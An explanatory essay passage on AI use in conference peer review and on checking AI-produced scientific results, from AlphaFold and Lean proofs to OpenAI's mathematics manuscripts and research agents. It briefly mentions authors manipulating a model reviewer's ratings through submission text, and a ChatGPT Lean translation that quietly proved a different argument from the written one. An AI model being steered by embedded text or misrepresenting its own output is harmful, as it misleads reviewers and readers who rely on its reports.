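Kim and colleagues later surveyed 1,486 people who had worked on the 2026 reviews. Of the reviewers under the ban, 22.5% said they had used a language model anyway. Of those under the permissive policy, 36.5% reported at least one forbidden use. The true rates could well be higher, because the survey left out people already caught breaking the rules, and holders of the conference's top reviewing award were more likely to respond.

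Noncompliance makes the two groups more alike, which shrinks any difference between them. The size of this effect depends on how many reviewers used a model, and the available measures differ. In the survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban and 91.5% under the permissive policy reported some use, a gap of 69 percentage points. The researchers ran a sample of reviews through Pangram, a commercial program that classifies text as human-written, AI-generated or mixed. Among the randomised reviewers, it detected signs of AI in 52% of reviews under the ban and 65% under the permissive policy, a gap of 13 points.

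Suppose using a model raised a reviewer's score by 0.2 points. With the survey's gap, the two groups' scores would differ by about 0.14 (0.2 × 0.69). The experiment would probably have detected that, since the margin of error in the paired comparison was about 0.07. With Pangram's gap, the difference would be only about 0.03 (0.2 × 0.13), too small to detect.

The two measures are hard to reconcile. If the survey answers were true of all the randomised reviewers, and Pangram was equally accurate for both groups, Pangram would have to be flagging nearly half of the reviews that people wrote without a model. More likely, quite a few reviewers under the ban used a model and either didn't say so or didn't answer the survey.

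The experiment provides decent evidence that, at a conference where many people ignore the rules, switching from a ban on AI to allowing limited AI help hardly changes which papers are accepted. This finding is useful to an organiser choosing between the two policies, but it doesn't show that AI has no effect on reviews.

### The 497 rejected papers

ICML enforced the ban with a different test. The organisers prepared the submitted files so that if someone gave a paper to a language model and copied its answer, the review would often contain a recognisable trace. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers identified 795 such reviews by 506 reviewers under the ban, and checked every flagged review by hand.

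Of those reviewers, 398 were reviewing as part of the bargain for submitting their own work. ICML rejected their 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, without considering them further. It also deleted the flagged reviews. Another 51 reviewers had broken the ban in more than half of their reviews, and ICML threw out everything they had written and removed them from the reviewer pool. (The 51 were among the 506, so some of them lost papers as well.)

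The organisers put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review at 1 in 10,000. A test that strict misses most violations. It flagged about 1.5% of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban, far below the rate the survey suggests. Reviewers could easily avoid detection by rewriting the model's answer, so the penalty fell mainly on those who were both dishonest and careless.

*Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*, a blog post on the affair, calls the exercise a farce. It argues that the conference already works like a machine for approving lines on a CV, and that more rules will only make it more mechanical and so better suited to language models. It also predicts that reviewers will learn to beat the test.

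The prediction is probably right, but the organisers had a reasonable case for acting. Nobody who strongly preferred the permissive policy had to work under the ban, and these reviewers had agreed to it. Agarwal and colleagues say they were punishing the reviewers for breaking that promise, not judging the quality of the flagged reviews. The effect on co-authors who had kept their own promises is harder to defend, since the organisers rejected their papers for reasons unrelated to merit.

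### Pangram's 21%

The best-known estimate of AI use in peer review comes from another conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Carnegie Mellon University researcher Graham Neubig suspected that AI had written some of the reviews of his paper for ICLR 2026. He asked for help on social media, and the company behind Pangram offered to investigate (Plagiarism Today, *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review*, 2025). The company scanned about 75,800 reviews and classified 21% as fully AI-generated. More than half showed some sign of AI use, according to a daily.dev summary of *Nature*'s report.

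The 21% figure is more reliable as an estimate of the overall rate than as evidence against any one reviewer. If Pangram wrongly flagged 1% of the reviews that people wrote, the true rate would still be around 20%, but reviewers would be falsely accused over about 600 reviews.

Polished reviews are a bigger problem. Kim and colleagues cite a test on 50,156 reviews in which five detectors often labelled a review as AI-written when a person had written it and a model had only improved the wording. ICLR allowed reviewers to use a model if they disclosed it, so someone who did all the thinking and used a model only for help with English might be counted in the 21%. If such reviews were common, the overall estimate could be quite inaccurate too.

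People take a detector's result on trust when they can't check it in a particular case. Nobody can look up who wrote a paragraph, and a reviewer who denies using AI usually can't prove it. ICLR also used software to look for invented references in submissions. That software made many mistakes, but people can look up whether a reference exists, so at least three of them could check each flagged paper before the conference rejected it.

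Published error rates would help if they came from reviews like the ones in question, but the detector's training data would still matter. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) notes that MELD, the detector it uses, was trained on peer reviews whose sources its makers don't name. An outsider therefore can't be sure that a test of MELD on old reviews is fair, since those reviews may have been in its training data.

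The organisers were suitably cautious about detectors. In its retrospective on the 2026 conference, ICLR (2026) called the detectors' accuracy "far from perfect". It ran two of them on all 76,139 reviews of papers that reached a decision, and told area chairs which reviews both had marked as entirely AI-generated. Area chairs were supposed to treat this as one sign of a poor review. But requiring two detectors to agree helps only if they make different mistakes, and polished English might fool both. An area chair can at least read the review and see whether it engages with the paper, which probably matters more to the authors than whether AI wrote it.

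### An official AI review for every paper

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) went much further for its 2026 conference. It gave each of the 22,977 main-track papers that reached full review one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system worked.

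A language model examined each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance. It could run code to test the mathematics and search the web for earlier work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. Reviewing all the papers took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper, which OpenAI covered by donating credits. The AI reviews did not include scores or recommendations, and they did not replace any human reviewers.

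A survey of authors and committee members drew 5,834 responses. On a five-point scale, respondents rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest advantage (0.67 points) in finding technical errors. But they also thought the AI reviews overemphasized minor issues more and contained more technical errors. Overall, 54% found the AI reviews useful and 20% didn't.

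Respondents chose to answer, and they knew which reviews came from AI. Authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did. An author may like a review that offers detailed suggestions and cannot get the paper rejected.

Only 13.8% of the committee members who answered said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, while 55.6% said it hadn't. That seems far from deference, but self-reports are weak evidence, as Wilson and colleagues' hiring experiment showed. AAAI also had no comparison group that could show whether decisions changed, because every paper got an AI review. Nearly half of the committee members thought the AI had found problems that a person would have struggled to catch. If those problems were serious, perhaps more than 13.8% should have changed their minds.

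### Feedback on 20,000 reviews

ICLR tried something more modest in 2025. After reviewers had submitted their reviews, a tool looked for vague or unprofessional comments and emailed suggestions, which reviewers could ignore. One reviewer had written that a paper might not suit the conference. The tool asked for an explanation of which parts didn't fit, according to Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*

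In a randomised trial covering more than 20,000 reviews, 27% of the reviewers who received suggestions from a language model revised their reviews. The revised reviews were about 80 words longer, and judges who didn't know which version was which found them more informative.

*How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) points out that this last result comes from only two AI researchers judging 100 pairs of reviews, all chosen because the reviewer had adopted most of the suggestions. The result therefore shows that following the advice can improve a review, but it is weaker evidence about the average effect of sending the advice. Extra length may also have made the reviews seem better, as it did with the padded reviews at NeurIPS.

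Chen and colleagues surveyed and interviewed reviewers who had used the tool, who welcomed help with clarity but resisted suggestions that seemed to challenge their authority to evaluate the paper. Such resistance is desirable only when the reviewers are right about the paper, since otherwise it wastes a chance to correct them. The tool mostly avoided this problem by commenting on the review and leaving evaluation of the paper to the reviewer.

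### Higher scores from AI-assisted reviews

Unofficial use may be less benign. Russo Latona and colleagues analysed reviews from ICLR 2024 and estimated that at least 15.8% were AI-assisted. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in this study, AI-assisted reviews gave scores about 0.14 points higher than human reviews of the same paper and raised its chance of acceptance by 3.1%.

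This result is compatible with the ICML experiment, although the two appear to conflict. ICLR's scores run from 1 to 10, so 0.14 points equals about 0.08 on ICML's six-point scale. Even if the gap in AI use at ICML was as large as the survey suggests, an effect of that size would have produced a difference of only 0.05 points between the randomised reviewers, which is within the margin of error.

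The ICLR analysis compares reviews of the same paper, which rules out the possibility that AI users were assigned better papers. But reviewers who use AI may be more generous, or less sure of themselves, than those who don't. ICML's randomisation avoids this problem, though ICLR's data probably include more reviews in which a model judged the paper.

Models can be lenient reviewers. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, review 1,441 conference papers. It gave inflated ratings to papers that people had rated poorly, but came closer to the human ratings on good papers. This is a problem because reviewers are supposed to keep weak papers out. The researchers also found that authors could manipulate the model's ratings through the text of their submissions.

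### Good criticisms that overlap

Scores are a poor way to judge a review, since two people can give a paper a 4 for different reasons. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) instead had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered, and whether the reviewer had backed it up.

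On a measure combining all three, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than those reviewers did, but their correct ones were more often important and well supported. About a quarter of the AI criticisms raised points that no human reviewer had mentioned.

Part of this advantage may come from the instructions, which limited the models to five criticisms per paper, while the human reviews contained nearly nine on average. A human reviewer who lists every typo lowers their own score, even though the list does the authors no harm. The scientists identified 16 recurring weaknesses in the AI reviews, including limited knowledge of which methods are normal in particular subfields and a tendency to lose track of material spread across several files.

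*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared reviews by Anthropic's Claude Opus with 134 reviews by well-paid academics. Another language model preferred the AI review every time, and three former journal editors preferred it in 87% of their judgements, according to Times Higher Education's *AI article review 'better than humans at their best'*. The editors' judgements are much stronger evidence than the model's, but they covered only ten pairs of reviews. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

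Neither study tested conference reviewing, where the humans a model is compared with may be weaker. Even so, the two studies make it hard to argue that it is irrational for a reviewer to consult a good model. A reviewer who doesn't know the statistical methods in a paper could easily do worse alone.

The stronger objection is that reviews become less independent when every reviewer uses a language model. In Kim, Yoon and colleagues' study, 21% of criticisms overlapped between pairs of AI reviewers, compared with 3% between pairs of people. An area chair will naturally take a complaint more seriously when it appears in three reviews, but if the reviewers asked similar models, the repeated complaint is closer to one opinion than to three.

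Language models may already be making peer reviews less independent. *Twice-Told Critiques* finds that reviews of the same paper have become less independent in substance as well as wording. The overlap has also grown among reviews that its detector did not flag for AI use. So either the detector misses a lot of AI use, or something else is making reviewers think alike.

### Asking the same model again

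A language model may give the same paper a different score each time it reviews it. Researchers at the University of Auckland had models review 200 ICLR papers ten times each. The most consistent model, GPT-6-Sol, gave the identical score in all ten runs for 56.5% of papers, and two other OpenAI models did so for just over 30%. Voss (2026) reports these results under the headline *56.5% Score Drift*, which is incorrect because GPT-6-Sol's score varied for 43.5% of papers.

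Voss presents this as a failure at a reviewer's most basic task, but ten identical scores is a demanding standard. If all papers were equally hard to score, a model that gave its usual score 94% of the time would produce ten identical scores for only about 54% of them. For at least 91.5% of papers, the scores stayed within one point.

Other tests found more variation in some models. *Style over Substance?* (2026) had six models review ten papers ten times each. The scores from GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 typically varied by about half a point, and those from Gemini 3.5 Flash by 1.24 points, a difference that can decide whether a borderline paper is accepted.

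Consistency is also easy to mistake for accuracy. *Into the Unknown* (2026) used models to grade AI agents' research submissions. GPT-6 Astra gave 86.5% of the submissions the same overall grade in four runs, compared with 57.7% for Claude Opus 5.5. On the stricter tests, GPT-6 Astra's grades were identical across runs, partly because it failed every submission, which is no help in telling good work from bad.

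For an author, the choice of model matters far more than random variation between runs. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), several models reviewed the same 150 papers. Google's Pro model rated 99% of them "weak accept" or better, while Anthropic's Haiku gave 7% such a rating. ICLR 2026 accepted 27.4% of submissions, so neither model's ratings would be much help in choosing papers without adjustment. A conference could correct for this by setting a different cut-off for each model, but *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) warns that it would have to recheck the cut-off for every new version.

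Human reviewers are inconsistent too. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees, and each time one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. A model that usually repeats its own score is more consistent, but it may be repeating the same mistake. When two committees disagree, their disagreement at least shows that the paper is a close call.

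### Where the reviewer's judgement went

ICLR's feedback tool is the clearest case of AI used as a check, because reviewers had to form their own view before they saw any advice. AAAI's AI-generated reviews were also meant as a check, though an area chair short of time could have relied on them more than the organisers intended.

At ICML, 74% of reviewers who used a model said they had used it to polish their writing, and 67% said they had used it to understand the paper. Polishing leaves the judgement with the reviewer. Help with understanding is harder to classify, because a reviewer who reads only the model's explanation of a difficult proof is relying on that explanation to judge the proof, even if they write every word of the review.

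Some reviewers clearly went further than the permissive policy allowed. Under that policy, 24% had asked a model for feedback, questions or edge cases to raise, 16% had it draft an outline or part of the review, and 15% had it identify strengths or weaknesses. One respondent admitted that the model may have influenced them "to change the final judgment". Such a change could be a sensible response to a good argument, but the researchers who submitted the paper would have no way to tell.

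Another 41% had used a model to check technical correctness, which the policy didn't mention. This can be an excellent use when the model points to an error and the reviewer confirms it. Treating a paper as sound because the model found no errors is much riskier.

About 84% of the reviewers who used a model said they had read and verified its output very or extremely carefully, but 17% would not say that they stood behind all the substantive claims in their reviews. An author who replies to one of those claims may be responding to something the reviewer doesn't believe.

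Area chairs, who recommend whether to accept papers, had no specific rules about AI. Nearly half of those who answered the survey had used it, often to combine the reviewers' opinions. An area chair might therefore read a model's summary of reviews that other models had helped to write.

Respondents blamed their workload for much of this and asked to review fewer papers. Some also suggested that reviewers should form their opinion first and use a model only for the wording. A conference that supplied its own AI tool could enforce that order by asking for a provisional score before the tool opens, much like the Colorado proposal to record an employer's judgement before the software's. The conference could then see how often the model changed a reviewer's mind, and send some of those papers to a second reviewer to check whether the change was an improvement.

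## Scientific results produced by AI models

AI models now produce protein structures, mathematical proofs and whole research papers that no person derived. A reviewer who doubts a step in a paper can usually ask its authors to explain it, but with these results there may be nobody to ask. A scientist who wants to build on them needs other evidence that they are right, and that evidence ranges from excellent to almost none.

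### AlphaFold's blind tests and confidence values

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding a protein's shape in the laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids.

Biologists had good reason to trust AlphaFold by the end of 2020 because of its results in a contest called CASP. The organisers release the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet published, so teams cannot tune their models to the answers. Independent assessors then compare the teams' predictions with the experimental structures. In the 2020 round, AlphaFold's typical error in placing a protein's backbone was about 1 ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best team's error was 2.8 ångströms.

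A good average doesn't show which part of a particular prediction is wrong, and Dell'Acqua's recruiters had this problem. AlphaFold therefore gives each amino acid a confidence value from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, which estimates how the amino acid would score against an experimental structure. Researchers calculate the true score from the distances between that amino acid and its neighbours. They find the share of predicted distances that are within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms of the experimental ones, and average the four shares. If these are 60%, 80%, 95% and 99%, the score is 83.5. DeepMind calls pLDDT values above 90 "very high" and values below 50 "very low".

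Researchers have to test the confidence values too. In 2023 Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues checked predictions against X-ray data from crystals. About 10% of the amino acids with values above 90 were more than 2 ångströms out of place, compared with roughly three-quarters of those below 70. The values are therefore informative, but they don't replace experiments. If 20 amino acids line a pocket and each independently has a 10% chance of such an error, there is an 88% chance that at least one is misplaced, though the real figure is lower because errors tend to cluster. Such an error matters much more to someone designing a drug to fit the pocket than to someone who wants only the protein's general shape.

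Suppose a biologist wants to know whether a patient's mutation lies where a protein binds another molecule. If the model's confidence scores there are above 90, she can go straight to an experiment, such as altering one amino acid and measuring whether binding weakens. If they are around 60, she probably needs an experimental structure first. Scores below 50 often mean that the stretch has no fixed shape. She also has to check a second measure, the predicted aligned error, because two parts of a protein can each score above 90 while their relative position is very uncertain.

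AlphaFold also usually gives one shape for a protein that switches between several, and it is poor at predicting how a single mutation changes a protein's shape. In evaluations published in 2025, assessors of the latest CASP round found that the entrants, many of whom built on AlphaFold, hadn't missed the overall fold of any single protein domain. Predictions for RNA were much worse when no similar structure was available.

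The same year, Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill tested AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins bind other molecules, along with three similar models. They replaced the amino acids that hold a molecule in a protein's pocket, and the models often still placed the molecule there. The models may have learned where such molecules usually sit rather than what holds them there. Lange's advice to stop deferring to a system outside the field where someone has validated it applies here, because AlphaFold's record on protein folding gives a chemist little reason to trust its predictions about how a new drug binds.

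### What a machine-checked proof guarantees

Mathematical results can be checked more strictly. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts produced by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model produced them during an evaluation in which it attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

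In Lean, a person or a model writes a theorem and its proof as code. A small core program then checks that each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier steps. Authors can mark a gap with the word "sorry", so a reader also has to confirm that the code contains no gaps and adds no axioms. If the code passes both checks, the formal theorem is about as certain as anything in mathematics. Lean is unusual among the tools in these cases because a mathematician can rely on the result without knowing the model's track record, since any step the model made up would fail.

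The proof checker Lean can only verify the statement someone has typed in, which may not be the theorem they intended. For example, the twin prime conjecture says that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by exactly 2. Suppose a model writes it as "for every number *n*, there are primes *p* and *q* larger than *n* that differ by at most 2". Lean would accept a short proof of this, because *p* and *q* can be the same prime. To catch the error, a person who knows the subject has to read the formal statement and every definition it uses. That is still far less work than reading a proof of several hundred pages.

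The code may also prove the right theorem by a different argument from the one in the written paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a bad proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 when *x* is 0. They asked for the same argument in Lean, but ChatGPT used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted the result. Someone who saw only that the code had passed might have concluded that the written proof was sound.

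Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between the written proof and the code in OpenAI's best-known result, announced in September 2026. It concerns whether solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion can break down, a problem that carries a $1 million prize. One estimate in the written paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, but the closest theorem in the code requires five, so it is weaker. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the code solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

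A mathematician can therefore rely on the formal theorem, but she can't reuse an intermediate result from the paper just because the code passed. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that translating mathematical text faithfully into code is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That rules out a perfect automatic translator, though it doesn't show how often translations of ordinary papers go wrong.

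A correct proof may not be new, and Lean cannot check whether it properly cites the ideas it uses. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had instead found existing solutions that the keeper of a website on the problems had missed. In 2026 OpenAI published a set of results on problems that it claimed had seen no progress for at least a decade. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used recent ideas without properly citing them.

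### The results without a formal proof

If each of the 372 families has one main result, about 216 of those results had no Lean proof. OpenAI warned that some of the unformalised work might have problems, and within a day it withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI says its own audit found the problems, but Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals.

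Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but this isn't an error rate, because nobody could have read the rest in a day. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. If he is right, it is reasonable to believe that most of the collection is sound, but not to build on a particular proof without checking it.

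Mathematicians often use each other's work before a journal has reviewed it, partly because they know the author, who understands the argument and would be embarrassed by a mistake. Manuscripts produced by AI models offer no such assurance, and some are very hard to read. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), a mathematician describes a colleague who couldn't follow the paper on one of his favourite problems. She also asked ChatGPT about one of the high-profile results, and it called the result "a serious hallucination". That is weak evidence against the result, because ChatGPT's answer needs checking just as the manuscript does.

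An average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing. If an expert needed a week to check each result, checking all 216 would take one person more than four years. When checking takes so much longer than producing the results, it is tempting to accept them unread.

Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. The most useful failures for judging reliability would be proofs that looked complete but turned out to be wrong. CASP publishes every team's failures along with its successes, which is why biologists know how good AlphaFold is. OpenAI gave the number of problems attempted but withheld the prompts and the computing time for each problem, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. An independent advisory group had recommended releasing both. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică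 sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that the group has said its involvement doesn't validate the results.

Later that month OpenAI announced a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, but didn't release it. Five physicists are deciding what to do with the proof and want to be convinced that it is correct. Until others can read or check it, they can only rely on OpenAI's claim.

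### Data leakage and the A-Lab dispute

Scientists made simpler versions of this mistake before language models could write proofs. A common one is data leakage, which happens when researchers test a model using information it wouldn't have in real use. Suppose researchers have four scans from each of many patients and set aside a random fifth of the scans for testing. More than 99% of the test scans will come from patients who also have a scan in the training data. The model can score well by recognising these patients, which doesn't help with new patients.

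In 2023 Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan surveyed reports of leakage and found that it affected at least 294 papers in 17 fields. One of their examples is a model that predicts high blood pressure from data that include whether the patient takes drugs for it. They also re-examined papers claiming that complex models predicted civil wars much better than older statistical methods. When they corrected the errors, the advantage disappeared. The survey shows that leakage can make a test result worthless as a reason to rely on a model. It doesn't show how common leakage is, because it collected cases that other researchers had already found.

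A dispute over the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, was about who checks the product. In 2023 its team reported that the lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, which they described as new. Software chose the recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and more software analysed X-ray patterns to decide whether the target was present.

Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and other chemists concluded from the X-ray data that the lab had discovered no new materials. They thought about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds. A predicted material might have two metals in separate, fixed positions, while the known compound has the same metals mixed at random across those positions. Their X-ray patterns can look very similar, and the software hadn't properly accounted for random mixing. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, accepted that a person could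 analyse the patterns better, but defended the lab's achievement in making its targets.

The robots' work may still be useful, since a lab that makes compounds without supervision saves time even if the compounds aren't new. The claim of novelty was weak because it depended on automated analysis, which an experienced crystallographer could have checked in the 41 cases before publication.

### Research agents whose papers the authors rejected

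In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the main research questions from two unpublished machine learning papers and gave each to an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, and computing power for experiments. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

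The agents did all the engineering unaided, reviewing the literature, repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. But the researchers gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had dropped their most promising ideas after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. One agent tried a few signals that might reveal when a model's data had changed. When they failed, it argued that no such signal existed, which its reviewer called "a huge leap".

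The agents were open about their results, including negative ones. AI-written reviews had warned them about many of the same faults, but they responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent. Most of the reported measurements were trustworthy, but the conclusions drawn from them could have badly misled a reader.

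The study was small, and its reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways, and the team plans to test stronger models. For now, the results support letting an agent run experiments that a researcher has designed, but they give much less support for accepting the agent's conclusions.

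### Do AI tools create an illusion of understanding?

Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, argue that accurate tools can mislead scientists too. People depend on what others know, and they easily mistake it for their own knowledge. In one experiment, people who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon reported understanding it better themselves, although they had learned nothing about how it worked. Messeri and Crockett think that scientists are especially likely to trust AI because it seems objective and promises to overcome human limits. They warn of three illusions:

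- believing that one can explain something because a model predicts it;
- believing that one is exploring every testable hypothesis, when one is exploring only those that suit AI tools;
- believing that a tool has no point of view, when it reflects its developers and training data.

The leakage cases fit the argument quite well. Researchers took a high score as evidence that they had found a real pattern, often without the expertise to see that the score was implausibly high. AlphaFold fits less well. It predicts a protein's shape without explaining how the chain folds, but that doesn't mislead a biologist who needs only the shape. The mathematicians are closer to a counterexample, because they accept that the Lean theorem on fluids is probably right but complain loudly that they don't understand it.

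Expertise and open criticism seem to protect people from the first illusion. The experiments that Messeri and Crockett cite mostly tested members of the public and students, who had less expertise and faced less open criticism. Messeri and Crockett also say that the risk may be low when scientists use AI for work they could do themselves.

The second illusion is harder for an individual to notice. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences and identified about 311,000 that used AI. They represented each paper as a point in a space where similar topics lie close together, and measured how widely samples of papers spread out. Papers that used AI were 4.63% less spread out than the others, and the pattern held in more than 70% of subfields. Scientists who used AI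 published about three times as many papers, so they have a personal incentive to keep using it even if their field becomes narrower.

The most likely explanation Hao and colleagues found is that AI research concentrates where data are plentiful. That supports the worry about narrowing, but their claim that AI "shrinks" the range of science goes beyond the evidence. AI papers were only 0.75% of the total, and if they add to other research instead of replacing it, science as a whole needn't become narrower. Most of the data predate language models. The study measured what scientists worked on, not whether they believed they were exploring everything.

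Mathematics may soon provide a better test of whether AI narrows research. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, though some of the increase could be because mathematicians became more open about using it. In 6% of the August preprints, the authors credited AI with a substantial research contribution. The problems that OpenAI's model worked on were so specific that some mathematicians suspect it chose some of them itself. Infobae reports that OpenAI didn't answer *Scientific American*'s question about this. If models start to choose research questions, researchers could look for narrowing by comparing those questions with the ones that mathematicians choose.
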